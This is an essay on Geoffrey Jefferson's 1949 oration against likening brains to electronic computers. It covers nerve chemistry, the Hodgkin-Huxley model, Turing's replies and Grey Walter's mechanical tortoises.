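# Geoffrey Jefferson on why nervous systems differ from electronic calculating machines

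## The 1949 oration and the "electronic brains" it answered

In his lecture "The Mind of Mechanical Man", given on 9 June 1949, the British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued against the claim that the new electronic computers worked like brains. Much of his case was biological. He held that nerve signals are chemical as well as electrical, and that hormones and emotion shape what animals and people do, so a machine made of electrical switches could resemble a nervous system only in part. The mathematician Alan Turing, who worked on the computer at Jefferson's university, replied in *The Times* two days later and again in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), which introduced the imitation game, a test in which a questioner who sees only written answers tries to tell a machine from a person.

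Jefferson (1886–1961) took his medical degree in Manchester in 1909. During the First World War he worked at the Anglo-Russian Hospital in Petrograd and then in France with the Royal Army Medical Corps. In 1925, back in Manchester, he performed the first successful embolectomy in England, an operation to remove a blockage from an artery. In 1939 he became the country's first professor of neurosurgery. Surgeons still call a break in the topmost bone of the neck a Jefferson fracture because he first described it. *G. L. Alexander* (1971), an obituary of a fellow surgeon, groups him with Norman Dott and Hugh Cairns as the "triumvirate" that made up British neurosurgery in the 1930s.

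Jefferson won the Lister Medal for 1948, for contributions to surgical science, and gave the Lister Oration as its recipient. He spoke at the Royal College of Surgeons of England in London, as the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/44*, the catalogue entry for Turing's own copy, confirms. Some web pages place the event in Manchester, including *Neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson Discusses the Differences between Computers and the Human Brain*, which has a map of that city beside the entry. The *British Medical Journal* printed the oration on 25 June 1949 (pages 1105 to 1110).

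### Nerve cells, hormones and valves

A nerve cell has a branching body that receives signals and a long fibre that carries them away. The signal on the fibre is the nerve impulse, which physiologists now usually call the action potential. It is a brief swing in the voltage across the fibre's outer membrane, produced by charged particles passing through. This swing sets off the same swing in the next stretch of membrane, so the impulse travels to the far end. The impulse is all-or-none, meaning that a stimulus below a certain threshold produces no impulse and any stimulus above it produces one of full size. A fibre therefore signals a stronger stimulus by firing more often.

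The fibre ends at a synapse, the junction where one nerve cell acts on another. In most synapses the arriving impulse releases a small amount of a chemical, which crosses a narrow gap and makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Some chemicals, called neuromodulators, change how nerve cells and synapses respond, whereas an ordinary transmitter just passes on a signal. Glands release hormones into the blood, which carries them to distant organs, including the brain, where they often act for hours.

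Computers of the 1940s used valves, or vacuum tubes, as switches. Inside an airless glass tube, a heated element gives off electrons, and a positively charged plate attracts them. A wire grid sits between the element and the plate. A small negative voltage on the grid stops the flow of electrons, and removing the voltage restores it, so one electrical signal can switch another on and off with no moving parts.

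Engineers used valves in computers as if they were always fully on or fully off, which makes a digital computer a discrete-state machine, one that moves in distinct steps between separate states. Its voltages vary a little, but this does no harm because anything above one level counts as 1 and anything below another counts as 0. In a continuous machine, quantities vary smoothly, like the height of the mercury in a thermometer, and small differences can matter. A nervous system has features of both. The all-or-none impulse looks discrete, but the timing of impulses, the amount of chemical at a synapse and the level of a hormone in the blood all vary smoothly. How much a brain resembled a computer depended a good deal on which of these features one considered.

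### Why people compared brains with computers

The all-or-none impulse was the starting point for the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. In a paper of 1943, "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity", they treated the nerve cell as a logical unit that is either on (1) or off (0) at each tick of a clock. The unit counts its active inputs and fires at the next tick if the count reaches its threshold. For a unit with two inputs, A and B, and threshold θ, the rule is that the output is 1 when A + B ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise. The threshold alone then settles which logical operation the unit performs:

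| A | B | Output if θ = 2 ("A and B") | Output if θ = 1 ("A or B") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An inhibitory input, which blocks firing whenever it is active, acts as "not". "And", "or" and "not" are enough to build any formula of elementary logic, and circuits of valves perform the same three operations. A single diagram could thus describe a net of idealised nerve cells or a part of a calculating machine. The model achieved this by omitting features of real nervous systems, including hormones and the chemistry of the synapse.

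The American mathematician Norbert Wiener brought the comparison to a wide public with *Cybernetics* (1948), whose subtitle, *Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*, defines the field he was naming. Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, reports Wiener's view that "the logic of the machine resembles human logic" and that machines might also learn. The book found ready readers in Britain. According to Husbands and Holland in *The Ratio Club*, it probably helped prompt the founding of a London dining club where young neurobiologists met engineers and mathematicians. The book was still more a programme than a body of results, and some fifteen years later Wiener wrote that its ideas had begun as "a program for the future and a pious hope".

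In Manchester, meanwhile, the engineers Frederic Williams and Tom Kilburn had their small experimental computer, the "Baby", running in June 1948. It held its instructions in electronic storage, so its users could give it a new task without rewiring it. The mathematician Max Newman directed the laboratory, and Turing joined the university that year. Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, records that Jefferson learned about computers mainly from Williams and from Wiener's book, which he called "entertaining". One of Williams's engineers later recalled that the team disliked even the word "memory" for the machine's store, because it encouraged talk of machines that think.

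On 31 October 1946 Admiral Louis Mountbatten, president of the British Institution of Radio Engineers, told its members that an "electronic brain" was now possible and that one machine might play "a rather mediocre game of chess". *The Times* reported the speech the next day, and newspapers abroad also covered it. Gonçalves shows that Mountbatten drew on plans for the Automatic Computing Engine, which Turing was then designing at the National Physical Laboratory near London, but left the machine's name out of the speech at the laboratory's request.

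Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist and one of Britain's leading users of calculating machines, objected within a week, in *The Times* of 7 November 1946. He explained in a 1949 book that the phrase "electronic brain" would lead the layman to believe that such equipment could think for itself, when in fact "all the thinking has to be done beforehand" by the designer and the operator. Hartree found the same point in Ada Lovelace, who had written a century earlier that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything. He did not rule out that someone might one day build a machine that learned, but he said that nobody had built or designed one yet, and that the name implied otherwise. Turing's expectations were already quite different. Gonçalves relates that Turing told the *Daily Telegraph* that same week that in perhaps thirty years it would be as easy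 to put a question to a machine as to a man.

### The argument of the oration

Jefferson began with the old wish to understand how brain and mind relate, "the one so finite, the other so amorphous and elusive". García (2024), in *Thought experiments in the Jefferson-Turing controversy*, points out that Jefferson cited the neurologist Hughlings Jackson to defend forming hypotheses ahead of the facts, and that Turing defended conjecture in much the same way a year later. Jefferson called the arrival of physicists and mathematicians in the subject "an invasion by no means unwelcome", since it brought fresh analogies.

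Jefferson immediately warned his audience of surgeons that medicine had a long history of analogies pushed too far, and he felt that they were "being pushed, gently not roughly pushed" towards another. García reads this partly as a claim that the answer had to come from medicine, though physics and mathematics could supply hints. The earlier failures are a reason to ask which features of the brain the new analogy covers before accepting it, though they do not show that it was false.

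Jefferson then turned to automata, the moving figures that craftsmen had long built for entertainment. He expected more from modern ones, built by serious scientists who might attempt a "cunning replica of a living thing". He drew on René Descartes, who in 1637 had proposed two sure ways to tell a machine in human form from a person. Such a machine could not use words to declare its thoughts, and its parts, each serving one particular action, would not be varied enough for it to act sensibly in every situation in life.

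Jefferson kept these tests but dropped Descartes's explanation, which credited human versatility to an immaterial soul acting through the pineal gland. Jefferson doubted that mental processes had any supernatural cause, and he quoted the Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley, who described thoughts as "the expression of molecular changes in the matter of life". He also granted conscious mental processes to animals, which Descartes had classed with machines. He suggested that variety of behaviour probably depended on the number of synapses in a nervous system.

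Since the soul could no longer explain how living things differed from machines, Jefferson looked for the difference in chemistry. He argued that the body was more than a sum of mechanisms because it concealed "all kinds of biochemical ingenuities". One could isolate a piece of nervous mechanism and describe it as a machine, but in the living animal the glands and the emotions altered what it did. He illustrated this with a mechanical tortoise, which he said another tortoise would find disappointing company. He also argued that the nerve impulse itself was partly chemical, and so a poor match for the current in a valve.

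Jefferson made two further arguments about the brain as a whole. The first was that nobody knew the final process by which brain activity yields what "we call, for convenience, mind", so nobody could say that a machine reproduced it. This is a fair reply to anyone who claimed that the likeness was already proved, but it does not support the stronger conclusion that the unknown process is not mechanical. García observes that Jefferson needed his other premise, that mechanism describes only fragments of the nervous system, to reach that conclusion. The second argument, closer to a surgeon's experience, was that a person can lose large parts of the brain without serious loss of memory, which Jefferson noted was "not true of calculating machines so far".

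Jefferson then took up Hartree's theme. He argued that a computer answered only the problems its operators gave it, by a method they had arranged in advance, whereas people build their minds through education and experience. Above all, a machine had no concepts of its own. He thought speech was the great step from the highest animal to man, but a machine that merely used words would still fall short, because it would have to form new ideas and find the words for them. In this part of the oration he also demanded that a machine write a sonnet out of felt emotion, a demand *The Times* picked out the next morning.

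Jefferson closed with the words "I end by ranging myself with the humanist Shakespeare rather than the mechanists", and the *British Medical Journal* ran an editorial in the same issue as the oration warning of the dangers of materialism. García argues persuasively that Jefferson was making a narrower point than a defence of the soul. He accepted that mind has a material cause but denied that the sciences of mechanism could describe that cause completely. Besides his physiological reasons, Jefferson complained that talk of mechanical thought helped "certain political dogmas" that make people unhappy, and that it weakens religious belief. These objections concern the idea's effects and have no bearing on whether brains and computers are alike.

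Jefferson conceded that a computer might solve problems in logic. He also conceded that one could imagine a computer so large that it survived the loss of some of its parts, which limits his point about brain injury to the machines of 1949. He compared the computer with a crane, which also outdoes human beings at one kind of work, and "willingly" allowed that the computer's means were "basically so similar to some single nervous lay-outs". He acknowledged too that most of the builders claimed nothing beyond analogy. *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the printed notes of a Manchester seminar held four months later, records him admitting that the respiratory system is mechanical. He objected to the step from single circuits to the whole animal. He thought the physicists greatly underestimated the variety and complexity of nervous mechanisms because they "naturally omit everything unfavorable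 to a point of view".

In 1960, the year before he died, Jefferson added a postscript, which Garrison, Morton and Norman quote in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*. He described the oration as the first paper by a neurologist faced with the new machines, and thought people had gone too far in identifying them with the brain. "It was a protest against jumping to conclusions", he wrote. He remembered Turing, who had died in 1954, as a friend who "believed passionately" that computers had almost solved the problem of mind and brain. Turing had been more patient than that, telling *The Times* in June 1949 that it might take years to learn what the machine could do, and predicting in 1950 that a machine would do well in the imitation game in about fifty years.

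## The nerve impulse: electrical signal or chemical event

On page 1108 of the oration, Jefferson argued that the nerve impulse is partly chemical and depends on physical quantities that vary continuously, as Gonçalves (2024) reports in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*. He also compared its speed with that of the new machines. He still held the chemical view in January 1952, when he told Turing in a BBC radio discussion that man "is essentially a chemical machine".

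The claim about chemistry concerns what the signal is made of. The claim about continuous quantities raises the harder problem of whether a machine that works in separate steps can match a nervous system that does not.

### What physiologists knew in 1949

Nigro, in *The Brain Electric*, traces the electrical view of nerves to nineteenth-century investigators who studied the impulse using the laws of electrical activity. One measurement from that period was already evidence against treating a nerve as a wire. In 1850 the German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz timed the impulse in a frog's nerve at roughly 30 metres a second, whereas a signal in a copper wire travels at a large fraction of the speed of light. The impulse is slow because each stretch of membrane has to generate its own change in voltage.

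A few months before the oration, the Cambridge physiologist Alan Hodgkin and his colleague Bernard Katz published evidence of how the membrane does this. They worked on the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which can be half a millimetre thick or more, and replaced part of the sodium in the surrounding seawater with sugar. The less sodium they left, the smaller the impulse. They concluded that the membrane briefly lets in sodium ions (charged atoms), which carry the current. Jefferson was right about the fibre itself, because its current consists of dissolved chemicals crossing a membrane, unlike the stream of electrons in a valve.

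Physiologists also called a nerve signal "chemical" when one cell released a substance that acted on the next. Otto Loewi had demonstrated this in Graz in 1921 with two frog hearts. He stimulated the vagus nerve of the first heart, which slowed its beat. When he moved fluid from that heart to the second, the second slowed too, although he had not stimulated its nerves. The substance turned out to be acetylcholine, whose effects the English physiologist Henry Dale had described in 1914. By 1936 Dale's group had shown that the nerves to skeletal muscles also release it, and that year Dale and Loewi shared a Nobel Prize.

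Transmission in the brain and spinal cord was more contentious. The Australian physiologist John Eccles argued that it was electrical, largely because it was so fast. McCulloch, in *How Nervous Structures Have Ideas*, puts the delay between the arrival of impulses at a cell and the start of the cell's own impulse at less than a thousandth of a second, and Eccles doubted that a chemical could escape, cross the gap and act in that time. In 1947 he proposed a purely electrical explanation of inhibition that predicted which way the voltage inside an inhibited cell would move.

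Eccles tested the prediction in August 1951 in Dunedin, New Zealand. He and his colleagues Brock and Coombs pushed a very fine glass electrode into motor nerve cells in a cat's spinal cord and activated an inhibitory pathway. The inside of the cell became more negative, the opposite of what his theory required. Eccles gave up the theory and became a leading advocate of chemical transmission. Some synapses pass current directly from cell to cell, as Edwin Furshpan and David Potter found in crayfish later in the decade, but they are a minority in the mammalian brain.

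When Jefferson spoke, physiologists accepted chemical transmission in the heart and muscles but still disputed it in the brain. The evidence that arrived two years later favoured him, but it did not challenge the all-or-none impulse, which people who compared brains with machines mostly relied on. McCulloch continued to describe nerve cells as relays (electrically operated switches), and remarked that computer designers would gladly exchange their best relays for nerve cells, which last a lifetime and keep repairing themselves.

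### Turing's replies

Turing too was more interested in what nerves do than in what they are made of. In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", he wrote that engineers could make fairly accurate electrical models of nerves, but he saw little point in it and compared it to building cars that walked on legs.

Turing dealt with electricity in a single paragraph of his 1950 paper. Babbage's Analytical Engine was designed to be entirely mechanical, and all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, since any of them, given enough storage, can do the work of any other. Turing concluded that the use of electricity cannot be what matters about them. He added that nerves and computers both use electricity because both need fast signals, that chemical phenomena are at least as important as electrical ones in the nervous system, and that some computers stored their numbers mainly as sound. He called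 the shared use of electricity "only a very superficial similarity" and advised anyone who wanted a likeness to look for mathematical analogies of function. García describes this as a change in the level of abstraction, from the material that causes behaviour to the behaviour itself.

Turing thus accepted Jefferson's claim about the chemistry of the nerve impulse but denied that it mattered. The claim is still a good objection to the view, encouraged by the phrase "electronic brain", that brains and computers are alike because both run on electricity, but Turing had never relied on that resemblance.

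Turing had more to answer on continuity, which he discussed under its own heading, "Argument from Continuity in the Nervous System". Gonçalves reads this part of the paper as a reply to Jefferson. That is plausible, but Turing named nobody there, and the two heavily marked passages in his copy of the oration are on other subjects. He had also been moving towards conceding the point on his own. Piccinini points out in *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* that Turing implied in a 1947 lecture that brains are digital machines, wrote in 1948 that they are probably continuous though "very similar to much discrete machinery", and stated flatly in 1950 that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine.

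His reason was that a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the size of the impulse that leaves it. Taken literally, this conflicts with the all-or-none law, under which a fibre's impulses are all the same size. The argument still holds if it is about whether a neuron fires. A minute difference in input may determine whether a cell close to its threshold fires, and a system with many such cells can behave quite differently from almost identical starting points.

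Turing agreed that a discrete-state machine must therefore differ from a nervous system. He denied that a questioner in the imitation game could take advantage of the difference, and he explained why with a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser. This was a calculating machine in which the turning of shafts represented quantities, so its answers were always slightly inexact. Suppose the questioner asks for the value of pi, which is about 3.1416. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what a given analyser would type, but it can choose at random among likely answers. Turing suggested these probabilities:

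| Answer typed | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The average answer is 3.1406. If the questioner asked a hundred times, the computer would type 3.14 about 55 times and one of the two extreme values about 11 times. Turing thought it would then be very difficult to tell which machine was which.

Turing's example is easier than the case it stands for. A real analyser might drift as its parts warmed up and give a run of high answers, which a computer choosing each answer independently at random would seldom produce. A patient questioner could notice this, and the programmer would then have to add the drift to the program. Persistent questioning can show that the programmer does not know the continuous machine well enough, but as long as that machine's own answers have limited precision, it does not show that the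 computer's separate steps are the obstacle. Turing claimed only that his computer would give the sort of answer an analyser would give, not that it would match any particular analyser on any particular occasion. A computer that imitated a nervous system in this way would behave like a person without copying any particular person.

Turing applied the same reasoning to single nerve cells in a letter to Beatrice Worsley, an early computer scientist, written in about June 1951 and printed by Gonçalves. He told her that she would not find an essential difference between brains and computers in the behaviour of neurons. He argued that if a stochastic process, in which probabilities govern each step, could express what people know about a neuron, a big and fast enough version of the Manchester computer could calculate "random samples" of the behaviour of any mechanism made of such neurons. He thought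 the difference between brain and machine was "largely a quantitative matter", but acknowledged that the storage needed might be more than anyone would ever have, and that even with enough storage people might fail to find the right program.

The letter's argument would fail if some part of a neuron's behaviour followed neither a rule nor a stable set of probabilities. The chemistry Jefferson describes is not an example of this, because chemists routinely describe reactions by rates and probabilities.

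The mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote the first widely circulated design for a stored-program computer, had granted most of Jefferson's physiological points before Jefferson spoke. In *The general and logical theory of automata*, presented at a conference in California in September 1948, von Neumann said that living bodies mix digital and continuous steps. In his example, a nerve senses blood pressure and signals it as a train of all-or-none impulses, which is a digital step. Other impulses make muscles contract, which changes the flow of blood. This step is continuous and hydraulic, and it changes the pressure that the nerve senses. Von Neumann pointed out that electronic valves, too, are continuous devices used as switches. He left the chemistry of the individual elements to physiologists and was more impressed by their number. He put this at about ten billion neurons in the central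 nervous system, compared with a million parts at most in any machine yet built.

Von Neumann was also at a cybernetics meeting in New York in March 1950, where the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard argued that the nervous system was more continuous than digital. Pitts, McCulloch's co-author, objected that the two were "not logical opposites". Piccinini similarly regards nervous systems as their own type of computing mechanism, because impulses are discrete but firing rates vary by degrees. On that account, Jefferson was right that brains differ in kind from digital computers, though Piccinini still thinks brains compute.

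### Calculating an impulse

At the Manchester seminar of October 1949, Turing suggested that a machine containing models of neurons might help explain memory, and asked what could serve as model cells. According to *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Jefferson had already complained that many such models were not worth making "because you already know what is going to result from them". The zoologist J. Z. Young, who had drawn physiologists' attention to the squid's giant fibre in the 1930s, conceded the logic but said one learned a great deal from such models intuitively.

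In 1952 Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model that met Jefferson's complaint. They used an electronic circuit to hold the voltage across a squid fibre's membrane at a fixed level while they measured the current, and they varied the sodium outside so as to separate the sodium current from the potassium current. They then wrote one equation for the voltage V. In a modern notation it reads:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

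| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C dV/dt | The current that charges the membrane. C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and dV/dt is the rate at which the voltage changes. |
| I | Current from outside, supplied by an electrode or by the neighbouring stretch of fibre. |
| g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) | The sodium current. g_Na is the greatest ease with which sodium can cross. The quantity m rises quickly when the voltage rises and lets sodium in; h falls more slowly and shuts it out again. E_Na, about +50 millivolts, is the voltage at which sodium stops flowing. |
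| g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) | The potassium current, which works in the same way. The quantity n rises slowly, and E_K is about −77 millivolts. |
| g_L (V − E_L) | A small, steady leak of other ions. |

The quantities m, h and n lie between 0 and 1, and each has its own equation. The equation for n is dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn, where α and β are the rates at which potassium's pathways open and close. Both rates depend on the voltage.

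An impulse follows from these equations without further assumptions. A small shock raises the voltage, which raises m. Sodium enters and raises the voltage further, so more sodium enters, and the voltage rises rapidly towards +50 millivolts. By then h has fallen and n has risen, so sodium stops entering, potassium leaves, and the voltage drops below its resting level before recovering. The event takes a few thousandths of a second.

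Huxley calculated this on a hand-cranked calculator because Cambridge's digital computer was out of service for alterations. He started from the resting values and worked out α and β for the voltage at that moment. He used them to find m, h and n a fraction of a millisecond later, calculated the currents from those and the new voltage from the currents, and then repeated the process. For a travelling impulse he also had to guess its speed. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage went towards infinity instead of returning to rest. The calculated speed was 18.8 metres a second, compared with 21.2 in the real fibre. Hodgkin remembered the calculation for the travelling impulse taking about three weeks. In 1955 Kenneth Cole and colleagues published solutions from a digital computer, the SEAC in Washington.

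Hodgkin and Huxley's work supports Jefferson's physiology in detail. Every quantity in the equation varies smoothly, and its currents are flows of particular chemicals. The all-or-none rule is also only an approximation. In 1970 Cole, Rita Guttman and Francisco Bezanilla found that warmed squid fibres give impulses of intermediate size, as the equations predict. But the same work is strong evidence against using that physiology to set a limit on computers. Huxley reproduced a continuous, chemical event in separate numerical steps on a mechanical calculator, and smaller steps can give a closer match.

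Later work also confirmed what Turing had written to Worsley. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through a single channel, a protein pore that lets ions through a membrane, and saw the channel switch at random between open and closed. The smooth quantities in Hodgkin and Huxley's equation are averages over thousands of such channels. Modellers who need more detail simulate the random openings one by one, producing random samples of a neuron's behaviour much as Turing had proposed.

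### How large a model one nerve cell needs

Hodgkin and Huxley described a piece of nerve fibre. A whole cell in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has thousands of synapses spread over a branching tree, and signals on the same branch can strengthen or cancel each other before they reach the cell body. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how much complexity this adds in "Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks" (2021). They fed random patterns of impulses to the synapses in a detailed simulation of one large cell from a rat's cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the cell would fire. A good match needed a network five to eight layers deep. A network with a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the cell's NMDA receptors, a type of synaptic receptor that responds disproportionately as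 nearby inputs build up.

The result differs greatly from the model of McCulloch and Pitts, who represented each cell with one on-or-off unit. But the depth depends partly on the kind of network. In a 2023 paper, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated cell by using a unit with slowly fading memories built in. They needed fewer than ten thousand adjustable numbers, while the earlier networks had needed millions. In a December 2024 preprint, Ido Aizenbud and colleagues, including Segev and London, applied the 2021 method to more cell types. They found that human cortical cells were markedly more complex than those of rats, mainly because the human cells had larger branches and stronger NMDA effects.

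These studies bear out Jefferson's view that physicists underestimated nervous mechanisms. If anything, they understate the case, because the simulated cells had fixed properties and lacked the neuromodulators that alter a living cell's responses. But they do not support the idea that a computer cannot do what a nerve cell does. The cell that Beniaguev and colleagues set out to match was already a program running on a digital computer, and the question was how big a second program had to be to match it. Nerve cells are not switches, but a computer does not have to represent each cell by one of its own switches. It can use millions of operations to simulate a single cell if necessary.

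Noise in nerve cells weakens one possible argument for the stronger conclusion, which appeals to infinite precision. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1994 that an idealised network whose connection strengths are real numbers, exact to every decimal place, can compute things that no digital computer can. If brains used quantities in that way, continuity would matter enough to support the objection. But Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed in 1998 that with a modest amount of random noise, such a network can recognise only the patterns that a finite discrete-state machine can. Nerve cells are noisy because their channels open and close at random.

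## The mechanical tortoise: hormones, emotion and motive

Jefferson's second example was a whole animal. He argued that even a computer that calculated nerve impulses to any accuracy would lack the glands and emotions that alter what an animal does. He illustrated this with a mechanical tortoise, an idea he took from William Grey Walter, a physiologist in Bristol and a leading expert on the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

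The mechanical tortoise Jefferson criticised was a proposal. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016) recounts that Walter described it on BBC radio on 25 February 1948, before he began building it. He said it would moan in cold, damp weather, avoid bright lights and scuttle back under the sofa at a loud sound. Jefferson's list of its dislikes follows the broadcast closely, and he credited Walter with having "ingeniously proposed" the idea. Walter may have had a prototype by June 1949, since the *Daily Express* reported in December 1949 that he had built one more than a year earlier. The machines he then showed to the press, Elmer and Elsie, responded only to light and touch.

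### How the tortoises worked

Walter wanted to find out whether complicated behaviour could come from a few richly connected parts. For two elements, A and B, he counted seven possible states: neither active, A alone, B alone, both independently, A driving B, B driving A, and each driving the other. This resembles Jefferson's own suggestion that variety of behaviour depends on the number of synapses. In the tortoises, the two elements were valves, each controlling a relay.

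Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, reconstructs the mechanism from Walter's unpublished notes. A single front wheel both drove and steered. A light sensor, or photocell, sat on the same upright shaft, so it always pointed where the wheel was heading. The shell hung on a rubber mount, and a knock or a steep slope moved it enough to close a switch. The two motors then behaved as follows:

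| Situation | Drive motor | Steering motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness or faint light | Half speed | Full speed | Wanders in loops |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | Heads for the light |
| Bright light | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |
| Shell knocked or tilted | Changes about once a second | Changes about once a second | Butts, turns and recoils until clear |

Two valves amplified the photocell's signal in turn. After both amplifications, a moderate light was enough to switch the second relay, which stopped the steering and put the drive on full. The wheel usually stopped at a slight angle to the light, so the tortoise drifted off course until the photocell no longer detected the light. The steering then started again, and the next run began on a better heading. A bright light could switch the first relay after only one amplification, which turned the steering back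 on. When something moved the shell, a switch fed the second valve's output back into the first. The circuit then oscillated and did not respond to light until the tortoise was free.

The tortoise needed little extra equipment to recharge itself. Walter put a charger and a bright lamp in a hutch. While the battery was full, the lamp repelled the tortoise at the entrance. As the battery ran down, the amplifier became less sensitive, so the same lamp had the effect of a moderate light and the tortoise went in. Contacts there connected the charger, and the charging current disconnected the motors until the battery was full, after which the lamp repelled the tortoise again. One of Walter's long-exposure photographs shows Elsie finding and entering the hutch. Holland concludes that someone had almost certainly disabled her steering for a 1950 BBC newsreel to make her run straight home, so she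 was probably less reliable at returning than the newsreel suggested.

### Jefferson's objection

Jefferson granted that such a toy could look very lifelike in a favourable situation, and that a good demonstrator might convince the credulous that it was a tortoise. But another tortoise, he thought, "would quickly find it a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Gonçalves quotes Jefferson's reason from the same page (1107), that nobody could explain animals or men "by studying nervous mechanics in isolation", because glands complicate them too much and emotion colours their thought. Sex hormones in particular, Jefferson wrote, "introduce peculiarities of behaviour often as inexplicable as they are impressive".

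Physiologists already had good evidence that hormones shape behaviour. In 1849 the German physiologist Arnold Berthold castrated cockerels, which grew up without crowing, fighting or courting hens. When he put a testis back into a bird's abdomen, detached from its nerves, the bird developed like a normal cock. Something from the testis must have been reaching the brain through the blood.

Jefferson had less reason to be confident about how the other tortoise would judge the machine. In the 1930s the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen found that male sticklebacks would court a crude dummy with a swollen belly, like a female full of eggs, and attack one with a red underside, like a rival male. The live fish had to be in breeding condition, so its hormones mattered a great deal, but the dummy needed none. José Halloy and colleagues came closer to Jefferson's case in 2007, when they put small wheeled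 robots among cockroaches. The insects accepted the robots as companions, and the robots could draw the group to a shelter that cockroaches on their own usually rejected. The experimenters first had to coat the robots with cockroach scent, which supports Jefferson on the importance of chemistry, although a coating is much simpler than a working gland.

Jefferson repeated the passage on the BBC in September 1949, this time without naming Walter. According to Gonçalves, he attacked Walter's machines twice more after Walter published a popular book, *The Living Brain*, in 1953, first in his presidential address to the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society that year and then in a talk to the societies of Manchester Grammar School in 1956. The philosopher Margaret Boden writes in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* that many scientists shared his low opinion and dismissed the machines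 as toys for nearly thirty years, partly because of the newspaper publicity. Roboticists took up similar designs in the late 1980s.

Jones points out that even if Jefferson was right in everything he said about the tortoise, the machine still shows that simple rules can produce apparently intelligent behaviour. Walter had set out to show this, and his machine did not have to satisfy a real tortoise to do so.

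### The Manchester seminar

Jefferson also doubted the value of the EEG, Walter's main scientific instrument. At the Manchester seminar of 27 October 1949 he called it too coarse to be of much use. According to *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, he said that an exposed brain gave no better trace than one inside the skull, and that the trace stopped when a man had to multiply 13 by 17. It also depended on blood sugar and many other factors, so one could never be sure that a subject was normal. This was an example of his claim that body chemistry affects the nervous system. J. Z. Young disagreed, saying the EEG was valuable because it recorded large groups of cells, and thought that comparisons between people or between animals would help.

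Jefferson's complaint at the same meeting, that people already know what a model will do, does not fit the tortoises well. Walter had wired a small lamp to the steering motor to show when it was running. In front of a mirror, the photocell picked up the lamp's reflection and stopped the steering, which put out the lamp. With the reflection gone, the steering and the lamp came on again, so the tortoise kept flickering and jigging. Walter had not planned this behaviour, which supports Young's answer that one learns a good deal from models "intuitively".

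Walter's interpretations were less well supported. He wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do this would be justified in saying that it recognised itself. He also described two tortoises circling each other, each drawn by the other's lamp, as a form of social organisation. Holland shows that the surviving photographs are poor evidence for either, because the tortoises carried candles to trace their paths, and the candles were much brighter than the lamps. Jefferson's remark about good demonstrators and credulous audiences was a fair warning.

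Jefferson and Turing had one brief exchange. Turing said that when a machine arrived at a contradiction, it could go back and look at the steps that had led there. Jefferson thought this counted against the machine, and asked whether human beings did that kind of thing. "Yes – mathematicians", Turing replied, and someone murmured, asking whether mathematicians were human beings. Gonçalves overlooks this exchange when he writes that the minutes show none between the two men. But he is probably right that they argued more fully in December, when Turing and Young went to dinner at Jefferson's house after another meeting.

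### Hormones as messages

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener had compared a hormone to a message addressed "to whom it may concern", since it acts on any organ that can respond to it, while a nerve fibre carries a message to particular cells. A mine may have a telephone system, he wrote, but people release a strong-smelling chemical into the air intake when they need to empty the mine quickly. He guessed that hormones might also spread the signals of pleasure and pain by which an animal learns.

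This description makes Jefferson's objection harder to sustain, because a machine can have broadcast signals too. A programmer can store one number that every part of a program reads, so that changing it alters everything the program does. The tortoise's battery charge was a crude equivalent. It affected the whole circuit and reversed the tortoise's response to the lamp in the hutch, much as hunger changes an animal's response to food. To show that such substitutes must fail, Jefferson would have needed to identify an effect of hormones on behaviour that no other general signal could produce. In the oration he called their effects inexplicable, which left the question open.

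Turing planned to give machines a simple kind of motive. In his 1950 paper he described a learning machine with signals for reward and punishment. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. He added that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine".

In the BBC discussion of January 1952, Jefferson said that hunger, fatigue and sexual urges affect human thinking, and that machines did not have to bother with being tired, cold or happy. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who also took part, drew the more constructive conclusion that a machine might need something like a set of appetites if it had to vary its attention to things around it.

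### Feeling and "artificially" signalling

Near the end of the oration, Jefferson said he would not agree that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written the work. He said no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, grief when its valves fused or the charm of sex. It could "merely artificially signal" such feelings, which he called "an easy contrivance".

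Jefferson made two claims that need different evidence. One is that a machine without hormones will not behave as people and animals do, which an experiment can test. The other is that a machine will not feel anything, however it behaves. The tortoise passage is mainly about behaviour and the sonnet passage mainly about feeling. The passages are also in tension, because if signalling emotion is easy, it is not obvious why the mechanical tortoise should disappoint its mate. Jefferson could have answered that a long companionship, unlike a single signal, is not easy to fake.

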